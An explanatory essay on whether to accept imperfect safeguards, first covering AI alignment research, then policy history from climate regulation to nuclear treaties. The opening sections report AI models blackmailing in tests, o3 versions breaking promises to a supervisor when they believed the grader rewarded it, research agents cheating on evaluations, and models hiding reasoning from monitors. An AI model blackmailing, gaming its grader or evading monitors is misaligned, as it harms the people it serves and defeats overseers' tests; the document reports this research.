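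Another method scored about the same and did better in the broader audits, using only about a twenty-eighth as much data. The researchers trained the model on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. These are quite unlike the tests, where the AI itself faces the temptation. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, the failure rate rose to 19 percent.

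In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent. None of this material involved blackmail, so the improvement is unlikely to come from memorising the test.

Good test scores can also mislead because of how models are trained. Developers train them partly by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's work and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. A model may learn to do what its developers want, or to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. As long as both lead to the same behaviour, nobody can tell from that behaviour which one the model learned.

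Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing a task and that OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, while the other learned the reverse. They then gave both copies a task they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

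As training went on, the model's behavior came to depend much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. An earlier version broke its promise 40 percent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 24 percent when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For the late version, the figures were 87 and 9 percent.

These versions had no safety training, so the figures don't measure how often released models break promises. But Højmark and colleagues point out that a model of this kind could score well on alignment tests by working out what the tests reward. Punishing its bad behaviour might only teach it what graders dislike in particular settings, and it might behave quite differently when nothing suggested it was being graded.

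### How far today's training reaches

Developers are getting much better at reducing failures they can measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to correct ten faults in small open models, including deception, flattery and power seeking. The agents spent up to 48 hours on each fault, reading the literature, proposing and testing training methods, and building on each other's results. Chen, Wen and Kirchner rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

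The best methods reduced all ten faults. They also worked on a test that the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers each had up to eight hours to devise a method. On all seven faults for which the researchers submitted ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human one, after about six hours of work on average. The comparison favored the agents, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

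Chen and colleagues caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier score. None of the reported methods came from cheating, but Chen and colleagues warn that an AI researcher more intent on high scores could manipulate the evaluation itself.

In another experiment, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, designed safety training for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 training examples, the early version reached an alignment score of 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the released model.

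All of this depends on a good measure of the fault. When the agents worked on a single test for a fault, their improvements didn't carry over to other tests, so the researchers gave them several at once. The agents can't target a fault that nobody has thought to test for. The researchers didn't check whether the gains would survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks. Kutasov and colleagues found that the gains in their own work lasted through a further round of reinforcement learning, but that round was itself aimed at preventing harm.

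Google's Gemini learns partly from examples written by another model. Engels and Nanda (2026) found in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* that deleting the examples that show an unwanted trait often fails to remove the trait from Gemini. In some cases, having a different model rewrite a small set of examples stopped Gemini from blackmailing people in tests, but deleting the same examples did not.

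Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This fits the success of the automated researchers, because a technique can work well against known faults and still leave a model unreliable in new situations. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay adapted from a document for Anthropic staff, evhub (2025) similarly judged most current models pretty well aligned but remained very worried about future ones.

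### When partial techniques add up

Developers seldom rely on one technique. Suppose a company has three safeguards, each of which misses 20 percent of dangerous failures. If their misses are independent, only 0.8 percent of failures (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) get past all three. But if they all miss the same failures, adding the second and third safeguards still leaves 20 percent missed.

Real safeguards probably share some of their misses but not all. Suppose three safeguards each miss 20 percent of failures. If 5 percent of failures are invisible to all three and the rest of their misses are independent, together they miss about 5.4 percent. Adding a fourth like them lowers that only to 5.1 percent, so the company would do better to look for the shared blind spot.

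Independent safeguards can together stop more than 99 percent of failures even if none stops more than 80 percent on its own, so no single technique has to be as close to perfect as Cappelen and colleagues suggest. Their pessimism is much better founded when the safeguards miss the same failures.

There is some evidence that inadequate safeguards can add to one another, and some that they can fail together. Kutasov and colleagues found that the gains from constitutional documents, carefully written conversations and varied reinforcement learning were additive. But they measured those gains with tests, and a model that optimizes for its grader's approval could defeat both the training and the tests, so several safeguards that look independent would share a blind spot.

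Safeguards that read a model's written reasoning may also fail together, because newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models. His team is working on methods that examine a model's internal activity directly. These methods may be no more reliable than the other safeguards, but they could be worth adding because they are likely to miss different failures.

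### Risk compensation

People sometimes respond to better protection by taking more risks. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American car safety rules had saved few lives because better-protected drivers drove less carefully. But Alma Cohen and Liran Einav later found that seat belt laws reduced road deaths, and they saw little sign that drivers had become more reckless.

An AI developer or government might respond as Peltzman described. In Binder's timing model, a government that fears destruction in a war would deploy AI once the deployment risk fell to 9 percent, while humanity as a whole should wait until it fell to 1 percent. Publishing a safety technique could therefore lead the government to deploy while the risk was still much too high for everyone else.

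But launching early with the technique may still be safer than launching later without it. Suppose the deployment risk is 12 percent and falls by a tenth each year. Without the technique, the government waits 2.8 years and launches when the risk is 9 percent. If the technique cuts the risk from 12 to 6 percent, the government launches at once, and humanity's chance of a good outcome rises from 91 to 94 percent.

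The technique does harm only if something, such as a treaty or a change of leadership, would otherwise have stopped the government during those 2.8 years. Suppose humanity would then have waited for the best moment, about 25 years from now, with a 97 percent chance of success. In that case, the technique makes things worse overall only if the government's chance of being stopped was above about 57 percent.

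A weaker technique is more dangerous in this respect. If it cut the risk from 12 percent to 8.9 percent, the government would still launch at once, but at almost the same risk as if it had waited. The technique would then do harm if the government otherwise had more than about a 7 or 8 percent chance of being stopped. Someone deciding whether to publish a partial technique should therefore ask who is waiting for it and whether anything else is likely to stop them.

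### Did human feedback make AI safer or bring it sooner?

The longest-running dispute of this kind concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the developer trains the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. Researchers worried about AI risk helped develop the method as a first step towards systems that do what people want. It later helped turn erratic text predictors into products such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022.

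Critics within the AI safety community said that RLHF had made models polite and useful enough to sell, drawn money into the industry and hidden faults that might have worried people. The technique did make models more useful. In research OpenAI published in 2022, people preferred the answers of a small model trained with RLHF to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times its size.

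Paul Christiano, who had led early work on the method at OpenAI, defended it in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He thought it had contributed little to commercial progress so far, because training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He also thought companies would have adopted it anyway as it became more valuable. Holding it back might have led people to underestimate AI for longer, then caused a more sudden jump when they discovered what it could do. He valued the method mainly as groundwork for harder research, such as using AI to help people judge work they can't easily check, but he did not think all progress on RLHF counted as progress on alignment.

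Later experience partly supports both sides. According to Kutasov and colleagues, training on human feedback in ordinary chats was enough to align models when people used them mostly for chatting, but not once models began to act on their own with software tools. They think this gap in training was largely responsible for the blackmail in Anthropic's tests. So the method made an earlier generation of products safer, but it left a weakness that became more serious as models grew more capable.

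Whether developing RLHF was worthwhile depends on how much sooner dangerous AI will arrive because of it. Suppose, as in the earlier examples, that safety research cuts the deployment risk by a tenth each year. If RLHF brought dangerous AI forward by six months, the lost research time would leave the risk at 20 percent instead of about 19, so RLHF would have to lower the risk by at least one percentage point to make up for it. If it brought dangerous AI forward by two years, it would have to lower the risk by about four points. Christiano and his critics disagree mostly about how much sooner dangerous AI will arrive because of RLHF, and neither side can observe what companies would have done without it.

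## Do weak measures block stronger ones or prepare the way for them?

The legislator guessed that she would have a 20 percent chance of getting mandatory testing after accepting disclosure. That guess should be lower if disclosure makes testing less likely, an effect called crowding out, and higher if disclosure is a stepping stone to testing.

Researchers have looked for both effects, mostly in climate policy, where governments have tried many weak measures. Those who run survey experiments often find that weak measures crowd out stronger ones, while those who follow laws over decades often find that weak measures prepare the way for stronger ones.

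### The lure of an easy option

In 2019, three researchers in the United States published six experiments on whether a painless policy draws support away from a painful one. The painful policy was usually a carbon tax of $40 a ton. The painless one was a nudge, which steers people's choices without forbidding or taxing anything. Under this nudge, electricity companies would enrol households in a renewable energy plan by default but let them opt out.

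In the first experiment, 201 people recruited online imagined that they were policymakers. Half could either adopt the tax or do nothing, and 70 percent of them adopted it. The others could adopt the tax, the nudge, both or neither, and only 55 percent of them adopted the tax. Having the nudge available made people less willing to adopt the tax, even though they could have chosen both.

The table shows support for the stronger policy in the first five experiments. The last four rows compare people who decided on the stronger policy first with people who decided on the nudge first.

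| Participants | Stronger policy | Nudge | Support without the nudge, or before it | Support with the nudge, or after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 201 people recruited online | Carbon tax | Green energy | 70% | 55% |
| Half of 800 people recruited online | Carbon tax | Green energy | 72% | 63% |
| The other half | Carbon tax, described as more painful | Green energy | 46% | 38% |
| Half of 802 people recruited online | Carbon tax, described as more painful | Green energy | 45% | 26% |
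| The other half | Carbon tax, described as more painful | Retirement saving | 44% | 44% |
| Half of 1,208 people recruited online | Carbon tax | Green energy | 61% | 43% |
| The other half | Larger social security system | Retirement saving | 59% | 41% |
| 641 alumni of a public policy school | Carbon tax | Green energy | 76% | 59% |
| The same alumni | Larger social security system | Retirement saving | 64% | 54% |

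A few of these drops, such as the one from 72 to 63 percent, could be due to chance, but together the climate experiments leave little doubt about the effect. The nudge on retirement saving didn't reduce support for the carbon tax, so people weren't just reluctant to adopt two policies at once. Support also fell among the alumni, even though they had trained in public policy and more than half had held jobs that influenced it.

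The researchers thought the nudge reduced support for the tax by giving people false hope. Participants generally rated the nudge about as effective as the tax or more so, although the tax would cut emissions far more. In the sixth experiment, considering the nudge first lowered support for the tax from 70 to 60 percent. When the researchers also explained how little the nudge would achieve, support for the tax was 72 percent. Pointing out that the tax revenue could pay for cuts in other taxes worked equally well. Support for the nudge stayed close to 80 percent throughout, so explaining how little it would achieve did not measurably reduce its support.

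Whether such a drop could block a law depends partly on where support starts. A fall from 72 to 63 percent leaves a majority in favor, but a fall from 61 to 43 percent doesn't. However, the participants were making hypothetical decisions, and legislators don't simply follow surveys.

### Company promises and household effort

Companies can use crowding out to their advantage. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) ran experiments with voters, activists and government officials to test whether firms can prevent strict environmental laws by adopting modest rules of their own. Voluntary programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek tougher government regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in an industry had joined.

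This creates a dilemma for anyone who wants AI companies to make safety promises. A promise that covers the whole industry protects people better than one company's promise, but it may also do more to delay a law.

The delay may come with some benefits. Egorov and Harstad's theoretical model in *Private Politics and Public Regulation* implies that self-regulation saves administrative costs but leads to delays. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* cautions that the benefits may be smaller than those of government regulation and depend on companies making a genuine effort.

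People's own efforts can have a similar effect. For *Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy* (2017), the political scientist Seth Werfel ran survey experiments with more than 14,000 people in Japan. He asked some of them, chosen at random, to report what they had done to save energy after the Fukushima nuclear accident. Those people were then less likely than the others to support a higher carbon tax.

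Scientific American's *Small Steps to Save Energy Exhaust Political Will for Bigger Actions* presented Werfel's result as a finding about people who save energy at home. But Werfel randomised only whether people were reminded of their energy saving. Both groups had saved energy, so the experiment shows the effect of thinking about those efforts, which isn't quite the same as the effect of making them.

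A New Zealand experiment pointed the same way. According to Landcare Research, some of the 1,846 owners of small rural properties who took part first read about the importance of saving energy and reducing waste at home. Reading this lowered their support for climate policy in agriculture, but was less likely to lower their support for policies to protect biodiversity.

Other researchers have seldom found the effect. In *Moderating spillover*, thinking about one's own sustainable behaviour rarely reduced support for climate policy and sometimes increased it. Support fell only in narrow circumstances, which included describing the policy's costs as falling on individuals rather than industry. None of these experiments involved AI, but if that pattern holds more widely, crowding out may be weaker for AI testing than for a carbon tax, because AI companies would bear most of the direct expense.

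Strong measures can erode support too. *An empirically based dynamic approach to sustainable climate policy design*, which draws on a survey of 3,306 Germans, reports that enforced restrictions on how people live would provoke strong opposition, even among those who would adopt the same habits voluntarily. Someone who rejects a weak measure for fear that it will crowd out a stronger one should also consider whether the stronger one would cause a backlash.

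### How a weak policy can clear the way

Research on policy sequencing examines how one policy affects the chances of the next. Legal Planet's *Step-by-Step* (2024) explains that the first step in climate policy is so hard because powerful industries stand to lose and no strong interest groups yet stand to gain. It recommends using early policies to build support among groups that would benefit. *Policy Sequencing toward Decarbonization* (Meckling, Sterner and Wagner, 2017) argues that California and the European Union did roughly this by promoting clean technology before they put a price on carbon. Promoting the technology first lowered its costs and created businesses that wanted further cuts in emissions.

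*What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way* (Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues, 2017) describes how an early measure prepared the way for stronger ones in Germany. In 2000, the government began guaranteeing a fixed price for renewable power, when solar power needed about 500 euros of support per megawatt-hour. The scheme gave manufacturers and investors a reason to defend it and helped bring down the cost of solar panels. Germany later raised its renewable power targets several times.

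California's Air Resources Board had built up an expert staff over decades of regulating air pollution before it took on climate change. Earlier energy policies had also won over some utilities and created a renewable energy industry. In 2010, these businesses helped defeat a ballot initiative that would have suspended the state's climate law.

This order of events is common. Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff (2022), in *Policy sequencing towards carbon pricing among the world's largest emitters*, examined the G20 economies and 18 other large emitters and found a consistent pattern of policy sequences leading towards carbon pricing. The order alone doesn't show that the early policies helped, because governments might adopt popular policies first and turn to unpopular ones when pressure grows.

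Even if a weak measure makes a stronger one easier to pass, the stronger one may be just as necessary. *Modelling the impacts of policy sequencing on energy decarbonization* (2026) used a model of the American economy to compare strategies that begin with subsidies and strategies that begin with penalties. Starting with subsidies still required penalties of similar size later.

### Europe's carbon market, 2003 to 2018

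The European Union's emissions trading system began very weak and became much stronger. It caps the emissions of power plants and factories, which need an allowance for every ton they emit and can trade allowances. Leipprand, Flachsland and Pahle (2020), in *Starting low, reaching high?*, reconstructed its history from documents and interviews with 19 experts.

Under the 2003 law, each country set its own cap and gave away almost all its allowances. Trading began in 2005. Governments favoured their own industries and handed out too many allowances, which kept the price low. In 2009, the EU agreed to replace the national caps from 2013 with a single cap that would shrink by 1.74 percent a year. Power companies would generally have to buy their allowances at auction.

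An economic crisis and imported carbon credits then left a surplus of about two billion allowances. In 2015, the EU agreed to create a reserve that would take some of them off the market. A 2018 reform doubled the rate at which the reserve would remove allowances in its first years, provided for cancelling some of them, and set the cap to shrink by 2.2 percent a year from 2021. Prices rose to between 20 and 30 euros.

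The system's early weakness helped in some ways. Low prices contradicted the more alarming predictions about costs and gave reformers evidence that the system wasn't working. Free allowances led companies to lobby for more of them instead of fighting the whole system. Governments learned how much individual companies emitted, and the market gained a community of experts who wanted it to work. National officials found it so frustrating to negotiate caps with their own industries that they were glad to hand the job to the EU.

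Leipprand and colleagues also credit outside forces, such as the European Commission's leadership and the EU's international commitments. They deliberately chose a case where tightening was likely, because the EU had been raising its climate targets for years.

The EU's renewable energy law, which the same researchers studied alongside the carbon market, had more mixed results. A 2001 directive set loose national targets, and a 2009 revision made them binding. But subsidies in Spain, the Czech Republic and some other countries became so expensive that governments slashed them, and the experience made governments warier of stricter European rules. In 2018, the EU raised its overall target but dropped the binding national ones. The renewable energy industry was also slower to join the campaign for carbon pricing than some sequencing researchers would have expected. For years, supporters of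 the two policies treated each other as rivals.

The carbon market's slow progress is discouraging for anyone who fears disaster soon. The 2018 reform came 13 years after trading began, which is as long as the entire period in the legislator's calculation. Suppose that accepting disclosure gives her a 50 percent chance of getting testing, but only after ten years. Her score is then

0.3 × 10 + 3 × (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 4.8

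This is less than the 5.1 she gets from a 20 percent chance of testing after three years. A weak measure is worth much less to her if it takes a decade to lead to a stronger one. Accepting would still beat holding out if the weak offer lapses, because holding out then scores 3.6, but not if the offer stays open, when holding out scores 5.4.

### Why both kinds of research can be right

The survey experiments measure opinion shortly after people read about a policy, while the sequencing studies track what governments and companies do over many years. A disclosure law could reduce demand for testing in the month it passes but also create an agency that makes testing easier ten years later.

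The two groups of researchers also tend to study different kinds of weak measure. A voluntary pledge may not create a public agency, whereas a carbon market needs officials to run it and gives companies and researchers a reason to become experts in it. Crowding out may therefore be a bigger danger with measures that leave no organisation in place to push for stronger ones.

The experimenters assigned people to groups at random, so they can be fairly confident that the nudge caused the drop in support, but they can't show that any real law failed as a result. Sequencing researchers study real laws, but they usually choose them after seeing how they turned out, and that choice can affect their conclusions. For example, governments repeatedly tightened the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, while Congress left the 1976 US chemicals law largely unchanged for 40 years.

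Studying only successful cases can also lead to false explanations. Suppose governments later strengthened 20 out of 100 weak laws, and 16 of those 20 had an expert agency behind them. A researcher who looked only at the successes might conclude that agencies made the difference. But if 64 of the 80 failures also had an agency, governments strengthened 20 percent of the laws with an agency and 20 percent of those without one.

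Pahle and colleagues acknowledge that it is very hard to show rigorously that one policy prepared the way for another. A researcher has to identify an obstacle, explain how the earlier policy reduced it, and show that a stricter policy followed as a result.

### What makes a measure easier to strengthen

The legislator may be able to improve her odds by changing the details of the disclosure bill. The case studies offer good support for an agency with its own data and staff, since expertise helped regulators tighten the rules in both California and Europe. But such an agency isn't enough by itself. Germany's emissions trading authority had about 160 staff, yet Pahle and colleagues report that it mostly handled administration and did little to shape later policy. A new AI agency would probably need the power to propose stricter rules as well as collect companies' reports.

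Businesses that gain from stricter rules can also help, as they did in California. Mandatory audits might create an auditing industry that lobbies for more thorough audits, though auditors would also want to keep the AI companies happy as clients. This prediction about auditors is only a plausible extension of the climate evidence.

The evidence for scheduled reviews is weaker. The EU built reviews into its carbon market from the start, and lessons from its failures contributed to the later reforms. But the renewable energy law also required regular progress reports, and its binding national targets didn't last. A review also gives people who want to loosen a law a chance to do so.

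One long American example supports leaving others free to adopt stricter rules. The federal Clean Air Act let California seek permission to set tougher vehicle standards than the national ones, and other states could then adopt them. According to Pahle and colleagues, this happened repeatedly and pushed federal standards upward. A federal AI law that overrides state laws would prevent states from raising AI standards this way while the override lasted.

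Uniform rules aren't always a mistake, however. The EU's carbon market became stricter when a single cap replaced the national ones, because governments had been competing to set lenient limits for their own industries. A uniform rule is dangerous when it stops anyone from adopting stronger measures, and a federal minimum that states could exceed would avoid that problem.

Only one of these features, openly admitting that the measure is insufficient, has support from a randomised experiment. In that experiment, explaining the nudge's small effect removed the drop in support for the tax. Raimi (2021), in *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support*, similarly recommends presenting small actions as steps towards a larger goal. But the participants in the experiment heard about the nudge's weakness just before they decided on the tax. An admission made when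 a law passes may no longer influence anyone years later, especially if the law's sponsors spend those years calling it a success. The legislator could at least write into the bill that disclosure doesn't make AI models safe, so that anyone who later wants mandatory testing can quote the law.

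## What happened when people accepted or refused flawed protection?

The legislator has to guess her odds, as people in earlier disputes did, and the results of their choices are on record. Several of these people misjudged something important, most often how bad things would get without a safeguard or how easily anyone could strengthen a weak one later.

### Smallpox inoculation in Boston, 1721

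When smallpox reached Boston in 1721, the doctor Zabdiel Boylston began deliberately infecting healthy people by putting a little matter from a patient's sores into a cut in their skin. This usually caused a milder illness and left the person immune. The minister Cotton Mather had urged doctors to try the method after hearing about it from Onesimus, an African man he held in slavery. Another doctor, William Douglass, condemned the practice.

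By Zabdiel Boylston's own count, 6 of 282 inoculated people died (2.1 percent), as shown in a table in *Zabdiel Boylston's evaluation of inoculation against smallpox* (Boylston and Williams, 2008). Of the 5,759 people who caught smallpox naturally, 844 died (14.7 percent).

Inoculation looks seven times safer than smallpox on these figures, but a healthy person who refused it might never have caught the disease. Inoculation lowered her risk of dying only if she had more than about a one in seven chance of catching smallpox. More than half of Boston's roughly 11,000 people fell ill, so inoculation was worth the risk for most people who weren't already immune. Opponents complained that inoculators turned away pregnant women and the sick, which would have made their results look better. The criticism is fair, but the bias would have had to be enormous to explain the whole difference.

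The danger to other people was harder to dismiss. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Life, Liberty, and the Pursuit of Immunity* (2014) explains that inoculated people had real smallpox and could pass it on if they broke quarantine. *On Infection from Inoculated Small Pox* (1811), a letter to a medical journal, describes a shopkeeper's child who was inoculated in 1796 and infected 17 people, 8 of whom died. For someone otherwise certain to catch smallpox, inoculation cut the chance of death by about 12.5 percentage points. Someone who caught smallpox from an inoculated person but would otherwise have escaped it faced a 14.7 percent chance of dying. If each inoculated person had infected an average of 0.85 such people, inoculation would have killed as many people as it saved, so it was defensible only with quarantine.

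Bostonians could not have waited for something better, because Edward Jenner's far safer cowpox vaccination came 75 years later. In the meantime, opinion shifted toward inoculation. Douglass offered it to his own patients when smallpox returned in 1730, and the Royal College of Physicians had endorsed it by the middle of the century.

*Fire with Fire*, a history of inoculation, argues that the spread of this cruder method also made Jenner's discovery of vaccination possible and prepared many parts of the world to adopt it quickly. Jenner could test whether cowpox protected people by inoculating them with smallpox and seeing whether they fell ill. If everyone had refused inoculation because it was dangerous, the vaccine might have come later.

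### The Baruch Plan, 1946

After the Manhattan Project, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and some of its officials wanted to hand control of the technology to an international body. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes the most detailed proposal, which a group including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer wrote for the State Department. The group thought inspections alone would be too weak, so it proposed that a United Nations authority own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant.

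Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan in June 1946, toughened it by adding swift punishment for violators that no country could veto in the Security Council. Five days after his presentation, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed a simple ban on atomic weapons. Countries would destroy their bombs within three months, punish their own violators and keep the veto. The Americans considered this a hopelessly inadequate safeguard, since they would have to disarm first and trust Stalin afterwards.

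Neither side compromised. In December, ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then kept the plan from being adopted, so the United States, which had held out for strong control, got none. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, and the number of atomic and hydrogen bombs grew from under 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

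This case is weak evidence against holding out, because the weaker option, the Soviet ban, was hardly worth having. Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, and Gromyko later said he was certain that Stalin would never have given it up. In October 1946 a Soviet diplomat told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. Accepting the ban would probably have disarmed only the United States. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that any one of several causes would have been enough.

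Baruch still bargained badly. The veto he fought over mattered little, because if a country broke the treaty, the others could go to war whatever the Security Council decided. Critics pointed this out at the time, but he had told the American public that abolishing the veto was essential, which left him little room to give way. His plan also asked the Soviet Union to reveal its uranium resources before the United States gave up anything comparable.

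American officials also misjudged their fallback, the atomic monopoly, which many expected to keep for years. A Washington joke had it that the Russians couldn't deliver a bomb in a suitcase because they didn't know how to make a suitcase. Yet Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two senior government scientific advisers, had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, four years after the first American test.

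The inspections that Oppenheimer's group thought too weak later became normal practice. The International Atomic Energy Agency relies on them today, according to a history of the plan by the Y-12 National Security Complex, an American nuclear weapons plant. The inspections never stopped the superpowers from building bombs, but they make it harder for other countries to build them in secret.

### The Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963

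In the 1950s the nuclear powers tested their bombs mostly in the open air, and people around the world came to fear the fallout. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) cites a government study that tentatively concluded that fallout from that decade's tests may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States.

The better safeguard was a ban on all nuclear tests, but underground explosions were hard to tell from earthquakes, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites in the Soviet Union. It first asked for about 20 inspections a year, then came down to between 8 and 10, and President Kennedy was willing to consider 6 or even 5. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered 2 or 3 and refused to go higher. He thought the inspectors would be spies, and he later wrote that they would have discovered how weak his country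 was.

Part of this disagreement came from a mistake by American Air Force scientists, who had greatly overestimated the number of small earthquakes in the Soviet Union. As a result, the negotiators thought they needed more inspections than they did. The work was so secret that nobody found the error for years. But agreeing on the number of inspections wouldn't have been enough, because the two sides also disagreed about how inspections would work, America's military chiefs wanted to keep testing, and conservative senators demanded a system that nobody could evade.

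The weaker option was to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect cheating from a distance. President Eisenhower proposed a version of this in April 1959, but Khrushchev rejected it because he wanted a full ban. In August 1962, according to the IAEA, the United States and Britain offered both a full ban and a limited one. Khrushchev kept rejecting the limited ban until late spring 1963, and the Soviet Union signed it that August.

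The limited test ban offered in 1959 stayed open for four years, but holding out for a stronger one still did harm. The United States and the Soviet Union had voluntarily stopped nuclear testing in 1958, but they resumed in September 1961. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* lists 244 American and Soviet tests in 1961 and 1962, many in the open air. If the two countries had agreed to the limited ban in 1959 and kept to it, they would have had to conduct those tests underground.

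The treaty reduced fallout as promised. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, fallout began to approach natural levels, even though France and China kept testing in the atmosphere for years. But the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had carried out 591 tests by the end of 1963 and carried out 1,199 more afterwards, nearly all of them underground. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, thinks the treaty did little to limit the superpowers' arms race but slowed the spread of nuclear weapons by making tests much more expensive.

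The limited treaty may also have made a full ban harder to get. An encyclopedia entry, *Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, says that public pressure for a full ban eased once the most visible tests had stopped. The American military chiefs also set conditions on future testing in return for their support, so the treaty came with a commitment to keep testing, which a full ban would have ended. However, five years of talks had failed to produce a full ban, and nobody had a convincing plan for getting one the following year.

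The United States and other countries did not sign a comprehensive test ban treaty until 1996, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. Tonga became the 179th state to ratify it in July 2026, according to the CTBTO's *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026). But the treaty is still not in force because it needs ratification by nine more countries, including Russia, which withdrew its ratification. In late 2025 the United States and Russia both threatened to resume testing, as Lederer (2026) reported in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*. Even so, North Korea is the only country known to have tested a nuclear weapon since 1998.

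### The American chemicals law, 1976

Congress had argued since 1971 over how closely the government should screen industrial chemicals before companies could sell them. Both houses had passed bills but couldn't agree on a common version until they compromised on the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976. The act let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ban dangerous chemicals, but it exempted chemicals already on the market from the review required for new ones. About 55,000 chemicals were exempt, according to Discover's *New Law Lets EPA Ban Toxic Chemicals*.

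The exemption was easy to see in 1976, but another weakness did at least as much damage. Before restricting a chemical, the EPA had to show that it had chosen the "least burdensome" way of dealing with the danger. In 1989, after ten years of work, it banned most products containing asbestos, which causes cancer. Manufacturers sued, and in 1991 a federal appeals court overturned most of the ban because the agency hadn't met that requirement, as *10 Years of the Lautenberg Act* (2026) explains. Because the EPA couldn't ban even asbestos, it had little hope of banning other chemicals and largely stopped trying.

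Over 40 years, the EPA regulated less than 1 percent of existing chemicals, according to UCSF's *EPA's failure to properly implement TSCA puts lives at risk*. Pearson, writing in BuildingGreen when the law was reformed, counted five chemicals or groups of chemicals that the agency had managed to restrict or ban. These included asbestos and PCBs, toxic industrial fluids that Congress had singled out in the law.

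Congress rewrote the law in June 2016 and dropped the "least burdensome" requirement. The new law also gave the EPA enforceable deadlines and money from industry fees, according to Toxic-Free Future's *An abbreviated guide to the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety*. In 2024 the agency banned the one kind of asbestos that companies still imported, 35 years after it first tried to ban asbestos. The Environmental Defense Fund's *How our bedrock chemical safety law, the Lautenberg Act, protects us* (2025) warned that Congress was considering weakening the law.

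State laws helped bring about the reform. While the 1976 Act did little, states passed their own rules, and companies grew tired of complying with a different set in each state. This gave them a reason to accept a stronger national law in exchange for some limits on what states could do. If the 1976 Act had stopped states from acting, the industry would have had much less reason to bargain.

It isn't clear that Congress should have rejected the 1976 compromise. The political climate became less friendly to regulation in the following years, so a stronger bill might never have passed. But supporters could have fought harder over the standard of proof. That standard looked like a technicality but mattered more than the power to ban chemicals, which the EPA could hardly use.

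### The Montreal Protocol, 1987

CFCs are gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, foam and spray cans. They damage the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet radiation. During the negotiations in Montreal, the United States pushed for a 95 percent cut, while the European Community, home to several large producers, wanted a much smaller one. They compromised, and developed countries were to reduce their use of CFCs to 50 percent of the 1986 level by 1998, according to the EPA's *Amendments to the Montreal Protocol*.

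The Montreal Protocol's supporters later acknowledged that its original targets were inadequate. When the member countries met in London in June 1990, Mostafa Tolba, head of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), told them experts now accepted that those targets would not save the ozone layer. He said the hole over Antarctica would take 80 years to close even if all production of ozone-depleting chemicals stopped at once. UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990) also records the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, saying that the targets had not been ambitious enough.

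The countries agreed in London to stop using CFCs by 2000 in the developed world and 2010 elsewhere, so the half measure had become a phase-out in less than three years. In 1992 they moved the deadline for developed countries from 2000 to 1996. Scientists now expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to recover around 2066.

### Why the treaty tightened and the chemicals law did not

Evidence of damage to the ozone layer grew quickly after countries signed the Montreal Protocol. Measurements from an expedition to Antarctica that autumn linked CFCs to the ozone hole. A later assessment found that ozone had also declined over the middle latitudes, where most people in rich countries live. The evidence against asbestos was also very strong, but the EPA had to both show that a chemical was dangerous and defend its choice of remedy in court, one chemical at a time.

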